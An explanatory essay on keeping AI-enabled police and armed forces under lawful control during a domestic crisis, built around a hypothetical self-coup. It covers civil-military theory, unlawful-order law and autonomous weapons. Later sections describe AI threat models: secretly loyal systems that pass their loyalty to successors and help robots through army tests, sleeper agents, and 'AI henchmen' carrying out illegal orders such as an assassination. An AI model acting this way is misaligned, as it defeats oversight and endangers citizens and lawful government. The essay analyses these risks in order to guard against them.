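# Keeping AI-enabled police and military forces under lawful control in a domestic crisis

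## Who commands force in a domestic crisis, and where AI enters

Police and armed forces are under lawful control when they carry out lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones. These two requirements seldom conflict except in a domestic crisis, such as serious unrest, a disputed election or a declared emergency, when a government may use force against its own citizens and people may disagree about who the lawful government is. For most of history, the outcome depended on people, because only they could watch a crowd, plan an operation or fire a weapon. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that work, so a leader may need the cooperation of fewer people, or of different people.

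### The order to clear the parliament

In a hypothetical case, the prime minister of a parliamentary republic loses an election but lawfully stays in office until the new parliament meets and chooses her successor. On the night before that meeting, with many of the newly elected members already inside the parliament building, she alleges fraud and declares an emergency. She orders the police to arrest the opposition's leaders, an army battalion to clear the chamber, and a drone unit to watch the crowd in the square and keep it away from the doors.

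The republic's constitution lets a prime minister declare an emergency and use troops against armed insurgents whom the police cannot contain. It also lets parliament end the emergency by a vote. The order to clear the chamber is unlawful because nobody inside is armed and clearing it would prevent that vote. But parts of the order look ordinary to those carrying it out, since some people in the square have thrown stones and police may lawfully hold them back. A drone pilot who can see only one street may be unable to tell whether he is protecting parliament or helping to shut it down.

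AI is used at every step. Face-recognition software matches people at the doors against a list of names. Planning software proposes which units to send and which streets they should take. Pilots steer most of the drones from a base outside the capital. A few drones carry weapons that could choose and strike targets on their own if someone switched that function on.

Something close to this happened in South Korea, though without the machines. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to shut the National Assembly and raid the election commission. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that the troops moved late, civilians blocked their way, and 190 lawmakers reached the chamber and voted unanimously to repeal the declaration. Yoon then lifted martial law, six hours after declaring it.

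### Two ways for control to fail

Control of armed force is legitimate when those the law authorises command it for purposes and by means the law allows. That control can break down among those who give orders or those who carry them out.

Forces can disobey lawful authority. Suppose the prime minister leaves office quietly, her successor orders the battalion back to barracks, and its colonel refuses. His refusal is a mutiny. If he marches on the new prime minister's office and takes power, it is a coup, an illegal seizure of state power by a group that commands or wins over armed force. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, distinguish the two by their target. In their widely used dataset, a coup attempt is an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They exclude a revolt by Nepalese police over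 poor rations because it never challenged the prime minister.

Forces can also obey unlawful authority. In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office illegally extends their power, for example by ordering a battalion to clear the legislative chamber. If the battalion obeys, every link in the chain of command has worked, yet the constitution has been overthrown. Illegal repression short of a self-coup, such as firing on a peaceful march, is the same kind of failure.

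Coup statistics can leave out this second failure entirely. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups and similar events from their candidate list because the leader was the one acting. Goldsmith (2024) counted such cases separately in *Power Grabs from the Top* and found 147 from 1950 to 2022. According to a primer in Asia Times, around 80% succeed. Both figures depend on which events the researcher counts, and Goldsmith reports large discrepancies between existing datasets. Even so, a leader who attempts a self-coup seems to have better odds than the South Korean outcome suggests.

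Measures that guard against a coup can make a self-coup easier, and vice versa. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyalists, the same people who would carry out a self-coup for her. Yoon had placed alumni of his old high school in key posts in the military, the police and the intelligence service, and GIGA's analysts think this personal loyalty helped break down the professional norm of refusing unlawful orders. Teaching every officer to weigh the constitution before acting makes a self-coup harder, but it also gives a colonel who dislikes the new government a respectable reason to ignore it.

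### The guardian problem

Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, calls the older half of this difficulty the civil-military "problematique": how to have a military strong enough to protect the state and society, yet obedient enough not to threaten them. Coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002, according to figures that McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, collect from earlier research.

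McMahon and Slantchev doubt that strength alone is the danger, and their model is simple enough to follow by hand. A general who stays loyal still has to defeat whatever threat faces the government, foreign or domestic, and then enjoys a benefit *b* (full personal rule being worth 1). A general who attempts a coup must beat the ruler's own guards and afterwards defeat the same threat, and he pays a cost *c* for trying. Write *p* for his chance against the guards and *q* for his chance against the threat. Loyalty is worth *q* × *b* to him and a coup is worth *q* × *p* − *c*, so he rebels only when

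*q* × (*p* − *b*) > *c*.

In the model, each chance is the general's share of the resources on the field, weighted by his competence. Suppose, for illustration, that an average general has resources of 3 and the guards have 1, so that *p* is 0.75, and that *b* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. Against a threat of size 1, *q* is also 0.75, the left side is about 0.26, and he rebels. Against a threat of size 12, *q* falls to 0.2 and the left side falls to 0.07, so he stays loyal, because there is little point in seizing a government that is about to fall to someone else.

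So a serious threat can make a strong army safer for the ruler. The dilemma returns when the general knows more than the ruler about how serious the threat is, because she may then arm him against a danger he knows is small. Such a gap in knowledge is plausible in a domestic emergency, where the security services usually estimate how dangerous the crowd is.

But under that model, every loyal general is a success, because it is about the security of rulers, lawful or not. Even a battalion that cleared the parliament for a ruler would pass. In *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis*, Maurer, a retired US Army lawyer, considers the opposite worry, that of senior officers who fear becoming accomplices to a civilian leader's attack on the constitution. He concludes that neither the constitutional text nor the statutes nor professional norms offer those officers clear guidance when civilian control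 and civil rights conflict.

### Loyal to whom?

Whose orders a "loyal" battalion will follow depends on what its soldiers are loyal to. Soldiers loyal to the prime minister as a person will obey her tonight and continue to obey her after her term ends. Soldiers loyal to the office will also obey her tonight, but will stop once someone else holds it. Soldiers loyal to the chain of command will do whatever the colonel passes down, so their actions depend on the colonel's own loyalty.

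Loyalty to the constitution is the only one of the four that leads an officer to refuse an order immediately. US officers swear to "support and defend" the Constitution. This loyalty is the most demanding, because someone in uniform has to judge the law under pressure and with partial information. It also conflicts with the main norm of democratic civil-military relations, which in Feaver's phrase is that civilians "have the right to be wrong". If an elected government orders a deployment that its generals think foolish, they should still carry it out. The norm covers foolish orders but not illegal ones, and an officer may struggle to tell the two apart in a crisis.

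Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes authority as delegated from the public to the government and from the government to the military. In the hypothetical case, the public has just withdrawn its delegation, but the prime minister still holds her authority for a few hours. Engineers who build AI for police or armies face a similar choice, because they have to decide whose commands a system accepts and what happens when two people claiming authority give different ones.

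### What the law allows at home

Police and armies take orders differently. Police officers mostly work alone or in small groups, each with personal powers and considerable discretion, and courts examine the results afterwards. In federal countries, police answer to many separate authorities. An army is a single hierarchy whose units train to move together on command. Goitein (2025), in *Preventing the Use of the National Guard*, observes that armies train to defeat enemies and can become an instrument of tyranny when a government uses them domestically. Democracies therefore leave public order to the police and use troops only as an exception, though the exceptions vary greatly in breadth.

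In Germany, policing belongs mainly to the federal states. Article 87a of the constitution, the Basic Law, lets the federal government use soldiers against internal unrest only when a danger threatens the existence or the democratic order of the federation or a state and the police cannot cope. Soldiers may then help the police guard civilian property and fight organised insurgents who have military weapons. The government must stop the deployment if either chamber of parliament demands it.

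The United States relies on ordinary statutes. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use federal troops to execute the laws unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorises it. The Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*, from a legal institute at New York University, counts 26 statutes that do authorise it. The most important is the Insurrection Act. As the Brennan Center's *The Insurrection Act, Explained* sets out, a president may send troops on any of these grounds:

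- A state's legislature, or its governor if the legislature is unavailable, requests help against an insurrection (section 251).
- Unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, whether or not the state agrees (section 252).
- Violence or conspiracy deprives people of constitutional rights that the state cannot or will not protect, or obstructs federal law (section 253).

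The Insurrection Act does not define "insurrection" or "rebellion". In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court held that only the president can decide whether an emergency exists. Later decisions left room for courts to intervene if a president acts in bad faith or makes an obvious error, and judges can still review what troops do once deployed. The Act does not permit martial law or suspend constitutional rights. Presidents have invoked it about 30 times, most recently in 1992, according to the Brennan Center. No president has invoked it without a state's request since 1965.

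The National Guard, the part-time force that each state maintains, falls between the police and the army. Who commands it depends on its legal status, as Protect Democracy's *Understanding the National Guard* and the Brennan Center explain.

| Status of the Guard | Who commands | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| State active duty | Governor | No |
| Title 32 (federal pay, missions the president may request) | Governor | No |
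| Federal service | President | Yes |
| District of Columbia Guard | President at all times | Disputed; the Justice Department says it can serve outside the Act |

The same soldiers can thus pass from a governor's command to the president's overnight. In June 2025 President Trump took California's National Guard into federal service over the governor's objections (Shane, 2025, *Lawmakers condemn Trump's use of Guard, active-duty troops in LA*). He used a little-known statute, and the Supreme Court later rejected his reading of it.

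The invented order would expose different weak points in each system. An American president would argue over the meaning of "rebellion", and would already command the National Guard in Washington, where Congress sits. In Germany, parliament could call off the soldiers, which is a strong check if its members can meet. South Korea's parliament had a similar power, and it worked because enough lawmakers got into the building.

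### Four roles for AI

The useful way to sort AI in this field is by how much human work it replaces.

*Surveillance and identification* systems replace the people who watch, recognise and search records, and police already use them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces several, including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States and vans with live facial recognition in Britain. It found that poor compliance by users could nullify human oversight in democracies as well as autocracies. In the invented case, the software at the doors belongs to this category.

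In *decision support*, AI informs or recommends while a person decides and acts, so it takes over work that staff officers and analysts used to do. Armies already use it. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which searches satellite, drone and commercial data for people and objects of interest. The US military reportedly used AI, including Maven, to generate hundreds of target recommendations in Iran. In 2024, Maven's algorithms reportedly identified a tank correctly about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. These uses were in foreign wars. Use in a domestic crisis is still prospective, but it would probably require new data and a new order more than new technology. US law may leave room for it, because the law bars soldiers from core police acts such as arrests but permits much indirect "support". A military system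 that picked out people for the police to arrest would fall close to the line between the two.

*Remotely operated machines* take the crew off the scene but leave a human at the controls, who can still refuse an order. They are also already in use. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Estonia's THeMIS, an uncrewed ground vehicle that has been used on the battlefield in Ukraine. THeMIS can also navigate by itself, so it belongs in this category only when an operator steers it.

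An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones are decades old; Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar, dates from the late 1980s. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting and has flown widely in Ukraine. The Pentagon's directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires senior officials to review whether they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Broader human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may satisfy this standard. Armies already field autonomous weapons, but using them to police a country's own population is still a future possibility.

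The last two roles overlap. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that one munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. Whether the drones above the square have a pilot who can refuse or no pilot at all may therefore depend on a setting, so it matters who has the authority to change it.

### Three positions

One response is to rely on the loyalty of personnel by keeping enough soldiers and police in every use of force that an unlawful order fails if they refuse it. A second is to build AI systems that themselves refuse unlawful orders, so that refusal remains a check where machines replace people. The third is to keep machines obedient, as weapons have always been, and put them under accountable and divided command, so that no single person, unit or supplier can direct enough force to seize power.

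Supporters of the three part on four questions:

- How reliably do soldiers and police refuse unlawful orders when the moment comes?
- How many people does a leader still need once machines do part of the work?
- Can an AI system recognise an unlawful order, and keep refusing it under pressure from those who control it?
- Do legal and technical limits hold when the people in power want them removed?

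## The case for relying on the loyalty of soldiers and police

The oldest of the three positions is that the people who carry out orders are the safeguard. Its supporters can accept AI that helps an officer search a database or plan a route. They object to AI that replaces officers in using force against citizens, because each replacement removes someone who might have refused.

### Why a ruler needs so many people

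In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) based the argument on a distinction between power and violence. She defined power as people's ability to act together, which lasts only as long as the group stays together. Violence relies on implements, so a few people can do a lot of it, but someone still has to use them. She wrote that even a tyrant "needs helpers in the business of violence", though he may need rather few.

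Arendt thought this explained how revolutions could succeed against modern armies. States have always had much better weapons than crowds, and they win any armed fight as long as their soldiers and police are willing to fire. Once those forces are unwilling, the weapons can change hands within hours, as happened in Hungary in 1956. She thought that obedience at such moments depends on opinion and on how many people share it. During the 1968 student revolt in France, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals there, and Arendt remarked that he would not have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

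She allowed one exception. Robot soldiers would remove the human factor, and might let "one man with a push button" destroy anyone he liked.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper is about a slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states, but its short passage on the security apparatus (the police, intelligence services and armed forces) also applies to a sudden crisis. It describes two ways in which the apparatus limits how a government can treat its people. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or individually. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both limits, because it could automate much of the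 work while making the apparatus far more powerful.

In the invented republic, the prime minister needs police officers to make the arrests, a colonel to move the battalion, captains and sergeants to lead it through the doors, and pilots to fly the drones. Any of them can refuse, even without open defiance. A captain can ask for the order in writing, or a driver can take a longer route. If enough people do this, the new members have time to meet and vote. The prime minister also cannot know who will refuse, and a leader who expects the battalion to refuse may never give the order. This deterrence could be most of the protection, although it is hard to observe because nothing happens when it works.

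Soldiers and police also have to answer for what they do. Nohle points out in *Reforming Military Obedience* that international criminal law has held soldiers responsible for their own actions since the Nuremberg trials. Soldiers and police may have to explain their actions to a court, and they have to go on living among the people they faced.

A ruler who relies on machines still needs people. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz notes that someone has to build, program and maintain drones. But he thinks programmers and electricians can justify their jobs to themselves far more easily than soldiers who arrest and kill dissenters. If he is right, replacing soldiers with an equal number of technicians would still weaken the check on a ruler.

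Governments may replace soldiers and police with AI systems without any plan to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues list among the reasons states will want AI systems that, if a state can control them, they do not take bribes, build up rival centres of power or challenge authority out of personal conviction. An honest interior minister would welcome less corruption. But the change would also remove the capacity to challenge authority out of conviction, which the case for relying on loyalty depends on.

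The argument is weak on whom the forces will protect. As Kulveit and colleagues describe it, the first tie covers only "the portion of the population from which it is drawn", so a ruler who recruits from one region or ethnic group can harm the others at much less risk. They support the wider claim mostly by historical analogy, comparing an automated state to "rentier" states, which live on oil and similar revenue, need less tax from their citizens and can become less responsive to them. The comparison is plausible, but it does not show how much protection a given number of soldiers provides.

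### Two accounts of where loyalty comes from

Two American scholars gave different accounts of what makes soldiers loyal to a lawful government, and their accounts lead to different armies.

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, set out his theory of civilian control in *The Soldier and the State* in the 1950s, and American war colleges still teach it. Maurer summarises it as a bargain in which the military stays out of politics and accepts civilian authority, and in return civilians let it run its own professional affairs. Huntington called this "objective control". It makes officers "politically sterile and neutral", and their loyalty comes from pride in an expert profession that serves society.

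An army on this model would recruit for ability, with little regard for background. It would train officers in the craft of war and keep party politics out of the classroom. The oath would bind them to lawful authority, whoever held it. If an officer thought an order illegal and the politician thought it legal, Huntington would have the officer give "a considerable presumption of validity" to the politician's opinion, since judges exist to settle such questions. On Maurer's strict reading, generals ordered to deploy at home would presume the order lawful and say nothing about its wisdom in public or to Congress. They would offer the president workable options and carry out the one he chose.

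This soldier is good protection against a coup, but he is useful against a self-coup only when the illegality is plain. Some evidence suggests that he would act then. A survey of more than 700 paratroopers in the late 1970s found that those most committed to the military as an institution were the most willing to follow legal orders they thought immoral, but not to follow definitely illegal ones. The political scientist Risa Brooks doubts that keeping officers away from politics keeps them neutral, because they may not understand politics well enough to stay out of it. For example, an officer who has never thought about how a parliament chooses a government may not see why it matters that the parliament stays open.

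In *The Professional Soldier* (1960), the sociologist Morris Janowitz traced soldiers' loyalty to their ties to civilian society. He expected military and civilian life to grow closer together, and he argued that soldiers accept civilian control partly because they share the values of the society they serve.

To produce such soldiers, an army would have to recruit from every region and class. It would also have good reason to favor reservists and short terms of service, which keep people close to civilian life. Training would include the constitution and the reasons for civilian control. The oath would be more a citizen's promise to other citizens than a professional commitment. This soldier hesitates in front of a crowd because the people in it resemble his family. That tie is close to the first one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

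However, soldiers who share their society's values also share its political divisions. In a disputed election, perhaps half the battalion voted for the prime minister and believes her when she alleges fraud. The soldiers Janowitz describes might then split into factions, or eagerly clear the chamber.

The case for relying on loyalty requires both the habit of obeying governments one did not vote for, which Huntington emphasized, and the reluctance to treat fellow citizens as an enemy, which Janowitz emphasized. Huntington's argument alone is a weak defense of human soldiers, because an obedient machine would be at least as politically neutral as any officer.

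In the United States, enlisted soldiers make the same promise to the Constitution as officers, but they also swear to obey the president and the officers above them, "according to regulations" and military law. Mark Hertling, a retired lieutenant general, thinks the drafters left obedience out of the officer's oath on purpose, so that officers would act as "constitutional circuit breakers". On that reading, officers are more responsible than enlisted soldiers for judging whether an order is lawful.

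### What the law asks of someone who doubts an order

The law gives a soldier who doubts an order much less help than the oath seems to promise. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law*, finds no exact definition of an unlawful order in the American rules. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, which governs military trials, a court may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys does so "at the peril of the subordinate". The only exception is a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime.

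An order must also come from an officer with the authority to give it, relate to a military duty, and not violate the rights of the person receiving it. These conditions do not cover the rights of the people the soldier will use force against. A general order or regulation must also be consistent with the Constitution and federal law, but few people could judge that on the spot.

Under Army doctrine, soldiers have a professional duty to disobey unlawful or immoral orders. But Maurer points out that American military law has no offence of failing to disobey. The law enforces the duty only indirectly, when prosecutors charge a soldier with a crime he committed under orders. Obedience is a defence unless he knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. This "manifestly unlawful" test is narrow. The legal scholar Mark Osiel says three things make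 an order's illegality obvious: its moral gravity, the irregular way it was given, and the clarity of the law it breaks. The test covers an order to shoot unarmed children but not most doubtful orders.

Put together, the rules produce very uneven risks.

| If the order is | A soldier who obeys | A soldier who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Is safe | Commits an offence |
| Unlawful, but not obviously so | Has a defence, unless he knew | Has to convince a military judge, who starts from the presumption that the order was lawful |
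| Manifestly unlawful | Can face trial for the crime, with no defence of obedience | Has a strong defence if the case comes to trial |

The middle row matters most in a domestic crisis, because a competent ruler will try to keep her orders there. A soldier who is unsure about an order is personally safer obeying it. Maurer, drawing on his own military service, thinks soldiers are least likely to question an order when it comes from someone very senior, when the task looks routine and when they trust the sender's judgment. He says nobody has tested this. The prime minister's seniority would count in her favor automatically, and she could do much to make the operation look routine by calling it crowd control.

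Nohle, a legal adviser on the law of war, also finds that soldiers who refuse orders may invoke only some of the limits that constitutions and international law place on a government's military powers. They can point to rules that protect human dignity, such as the ban on killing prisoners. American courts have not let them challenge a deployment by arguing that it is a war of aggression or that the constitution required someone else's consent. If the battalion empties the chamber without hurting anyone, its action is illegal mainly because it breaks the rules on who may decide the country's future. Soldiers under rules like the American ones would struggle to use that as a defence for refusing.

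### Proposals to make refusal safer

Maurer's limited "safe harbor" would protect only senior officers. It starts from a test that another legal scholar, John Dehn, devised for officials facing an unconstitutional presidential order. The official must reasonably believe, "to a moral certainty", that the order is manifestly unconstitutional or would seriously damage the most important constitutional principles. Any measures he then takes must be necessary to stop the order, do less constitutional harm than it would, and be likely to delay it long enough for others to intervene. Dehn also requires him to understand the whole factual and legal context, which rules out nearly everyone below the top of the national security establishment.

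Maurer would have Congress write something like this into statute, along with a procedure for officers to follow. The officer would first advise the civilian leader against the order. If the leader refused to listen or change course, the officer would report it to the senior members of both parties on the armed services committees. An officer who resigned in good faith would keep his pension, and nobody could treat the resignation as dereliction of duty.

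Dehn doubts that Congress can stop an abuse of presidential power in real time, or that it would often have the will to. The difficulty is worse in the invented republic, where the general would be reporting to the parliament that his troops are clearing. The safe harbour also does not help the captain at the door. It would still address one problem: a general who objects today can cite little except his own reading of his oath, which opponents can easily dismiss as partisanship.

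In his 2026 article, Maurer turns to the rest of the force and drafts a statutory definition. An order would be unlawful if it met any of these conditions:

- It directs a crime or another violation of federal law, state law or a treaty.
- It conflicts with the legal rights of the person receiving it.
- It exceeds the authority of the person giving it.
- It is contrary to the Constitution, including the powers of each branch of government and individual rights.
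- It is not clear, specific and narrowly drawn to serve a valid military purpose.

The fourth condition would cover an order to shut down a legislature, and it would take into account the rights of the people in the square. Maurer would also create two offences. The first is knowingly or recklessly giving an unlawful order, or knowingly passing one on, even if it came from the president or the defence secretary. The second is failing to disobey an unlawful order, which he would treat as dereliction of duty.

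The first offence rightly puts the risk on the people who issue orders and have lawyers to consult. The second is harder to defend. Maurer would keep the presumption that orders are lawful, so a soldier given a doubtful order could be prosecuted for wrongly obeying it or for wrongly refusing it. He says an unsure soldier should ask a superior or a military lawyer, which works when there is time and the lawyers are independent. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the senior uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, saying they would be "roadblocks". Eugene Fidell, an expert on military justice, argued in 2020 that the law was already about as clear as military life allows and that soldiers with serious doubts should get legal advice, so his argument also depends on those lawyers.

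Nohle's proposal goes furthest. She would give every soldier a legal right to refuse any order that he honestly and reasonably believes exceeds the powers of the person giving it, and she would let courts rule on the question. Soldiers would be free not to use this right, whereas Maurer proposes a duty with a penalty attached. Under Nohle's proposal, a soldier who obeyed a doubtful order would be no worse off than now, and one who refused because of a reasonable mistake would be protected. Her proposal therefore fits the middle row of the table much better than Maurer's.

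A common objection to letting soldiers refuse orders is that armies could not fight if they did. Nohle replies that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and that psychological research finds ordinary people tend to obey too much, even without a legal duty. She may be right that a wider right to refuse would cause little disorder, but the same research suggests that it might also lead to few refusals. A legal right would remove the fear of prison but not the pressure from the unit, which by her own account is stronger.

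### Refusing an order and taking power

Critics of all this have a serious objection. Nobody elected the soldiers, and a battalion that decides which orders deserve obedience is judging politics.

Defenders answer that refusing to act is different from taking power. A colonel who keeps his troops in barracks has stopped one use of force, but courts, voters and parliament still have to decide who governs. Dehn builds this into his test, which permits only delay and lesser forms of obstruction, and he thinks a coup would do more damage than it prevented. Maurer's safe harbour would likewise give an officer no power to arrest or remove a civilian. A 2020 open letter urged General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, to have troops remove President Trump from the White House if he lost the election and refused to leave. Maurer regards that advice as dangerous and wants the statute to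 rule it out. Milley later told congressional investigators that holding political leaders accountable "is not the military's job".

Nohle argues that a right to refuse orders serves civilian control. Citizens set conditions on the use of force through their laws, so a soldier who enforces those conditions by refusing an order is following the citizens' decision. She adds that soldiers owe obedience directly to their commanders and only indirectly to the elected government, so absolute obedience can end up serving a general instead of the government.

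The distinction between refusing an order and taking power works well for the prime minister's order, because if the battalion does nothing, parliament meets. It works less well when a lawful government needs force to survive. If armed men attack the chamber and the colonel refuses to defend it, saying he takes no side in politics, the government falls even though he has seized nothing. Kulveit and colleagues count this among the army's powers when they mention forces that let others overthrow a government. The distinction therefore limits what soldiers can do with their judgment, but it cannot make every refusal harmless. Whether a refusal is good or bad depends on whether the order is legal, which is why the unclear definition matters so much.

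### A human operator for every use of force

The loyalty position implies that a person should decide on each use of force against people at home. In February 2016 two UN special rapporteurs, Maina Kiai and Christof Heyns, applied this to protests. According to Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), they wanted officers to "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force" and called for a ban on autonomous weapons that need no meaningful human control. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

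Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that applies to policing as well as war. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people. Operators of other autonomous weapons would have to understand the system and be able to intervene, and the treaty would limit where and for how long it could run. At least 129 countries support negotiating a binding treaty. Most of the talks have taken place in a UN forum on conventional weapons, where states have concentrated on armed conflict, so the final text could easily leave out policing.

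Much of Human Rights Watch's case concerns what machines can understand. Police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. Those judgments are difficult in a crowd. Protesters may wear helmets or gas masks as part of their message, wear hoods for privacy, or push and shove without being violent. Someone throwing a punch may be defending himself against a counter-protester. An officer can read a tone of voice and try to talk people down, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine will ever do either as well. Police also have a duty to protect the people they confront, a duty soldiers do not owe an enemy.

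These doubts may be justified today, but machines may improve, so the doubts are a risky basis for a permanent ban. The loyalty argument is stronger because it holds even if the machines work well. A drone that identified every face in the square correctly and fired whenever the prime minister told it to would be more useful to her than an inaccurate one. Peter Asaro, a philosopher whom Human Rights Watch quotes, adds that tyrants might stay in power just by threatening automated violence and seldom have to use it. Protesters who face human police can hope that some officers will hold back.

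Human Rights Watch concedes that human soldiers and officers violate rights too, sometimes egregiously. It replies that people can also respect the rights of others, and do so every day, and that they can understand and face the consequences when they fail. The concession is compatible with the case for relying on loyalty, which requires only enough decent officers to make an unlawful order fail.

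The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) warns that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently" removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It urged the governments then meeting in Geneva to strengthen a draft treaty on autonomous weapons.

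Even a strict ban would allow much of the prime minister's plan. She could keep the face-recognition software at the doors and the planning software that picks the units, because neither is a weapon. She could also keep her armed drones, as long as a human pilot triggered any use of force. If one pilot could control several drones, she would need to find fewer people willing to use force.

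## The case for AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

The case for relying on soldiers and police assumes that governments will keep employing them. Supporters of AI systems that refuse unlawful orders doubt this. They expect armies to automate because rival armies are automating, and they argue that anyone who builds a machine to do a soldier's job must also build in the soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders. Otherwise, they argue, replacing soldiers would end that duty without any parliament voting to abolish it.

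### Singular loyalty

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies what may happen as AI overtakes human abilities. They write about AI that does not exist yet, which would outperform the best human experts at work such as strategic planning and hacking, and could run robots good enough to replace soldiers. One of their three worries is that a few people might keep such systems to themselves. The other two concern whom the systems obey.

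An AI system has a singular loyalty when its designers openly make it obey one person or small group above everything else, including the law. A ruler has to earn human soldiers' allegiance and can lose it suddenly, but to secure the obedience of AI systems she only has to persuade others to build them that way.

In the report's military scenario, tension with a rival power is rising, and officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. There is immense pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody gives clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances, including orders that could make a coup possible.

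The head of state in this story has an ordinary argument, the developers have done half of the right thing, and nobody needs to be plotting anything. But training will produce some behaviour when an order conflicts with the law, whether or not anyone has chosen it. If the invented republic had bought these robots, the night of the prime minister's order might be the first time anyone learned whether they would follow the law or the order.

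In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Davidson imagined a president arguing that AI systems need not check whether orders are lawful, because drones have never done so. The Constitution does not mention robot armies, and Davidson thought American law as written might even let a president deploy robots that obey only the president, though he believed this would go against the Constitution's intention.

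Forethought gives three reasons why such designs could get through despite public scrutiny. Leaders want obedient systems for everyday reasons and have the authority to press for them. Crises leave less time for checks. And correct behaviour is hard to specify, because laws, orders and moral norms often conflict, and each is a matter of degree. The last reason is also a problem for supporters of refusal, who would have to write the specification. Until now, armies have avoided the problem by building AI that follows instructions and making human operators responsible for using it lawfully. Once there is no operator, Forethought wants systems that sometimes refuse orders "even when a military leader insists they're legal".

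### Hidden loyalty

A hidden loyalty is a concealed disposition, instilled during development, to serve someone other than the system's official commander. Forethought calls it a "secret" loyalty and compares the system to a human spy. The most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, but it could also be a government official, a senior employee or a foreign power.

A company's chief executive could gain secret control of an army's robots through the AI systems his company builds. He first replaces his engineers with AI systems that openly obey him. He then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to the successors it designs. Eventually one generation helps build software for military robots. The army may test the robots thoroughly before buying them, but by then the systems that built them have been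 loyal to the chief executive for years and may work hard to get the robots through the tests.

In April 2025, Forethought thought it would still be very difficult to insert secret loyalties into a prominent AI system unnoticed, because doing so took much technical work and the deception that developers could train into models was basic and easy to discover. But researchers had already built "sleeper agents", demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. It is unclear whether inserting such loyalties will get easier faster than detecting them.

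A rule that machines must refuse unlawful orders does not protect against hidden loyalties. A drone with a hidden loyalty could refuse the prime minister's unlawful order in every test and still obey someone else in a real crisis. So this position also requires auditors, preferably from outside the company, who can examine a model's internal workings and training data. Forethought would also require AI systems that do development work to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. It lists this separately from "follow the law" because inserting a hidden loyalty may not be a crime. In another of its scenarios, a company trains an AI system working as an engineer to follow any legal instruction, and management rejects further ethical limits as bad for productivity, so the system would insert a hidden loyalty if asked.

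### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), legal scholars O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn the duty to refuse into a legal proposal. They define an "AI agent" as a system that can do anything a person can do in front of a computer, as competently as a human expert. Such an agent could operate a military drone or send orders to soldiers storming a building, though it could not storm the building itself. A law-following agent is loyal to its principal, the person it works for, only within the law, so it refuses to take illegal actions even when its principal orders them.

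O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following AI with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal. A henchman is careful, like a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit because a ticket could expose the cargo. They liken it to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes in an 1897 essay, who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it. They want agents to behave more like a person with what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view", who treats the law as a reason to act, whatever the chance of getting caught. They leave open whether a machine could hold such an attitude, since it would be enough for the machine to act as if it did.

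A henchman and a law-following agent would behave very differently in a self-coup. A henchman holds back only when its principal might suffer for the crime, and a prime minister who shuts down parliament will soon control the prosecutors, so she has less to fear than she would from a smaller crime. O'Keefe and colleagues tell a similar story, set in 2032, about an American president who is losing her campaign for re-election. Through an AI adviser, she secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a president might expect immunity after *Trump v. United States*, the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling, at least on the reading that the dissenting justices feared. A henchman would then have little reason to refuse, but a law-following agent would refuse because the order would still be unlawful.

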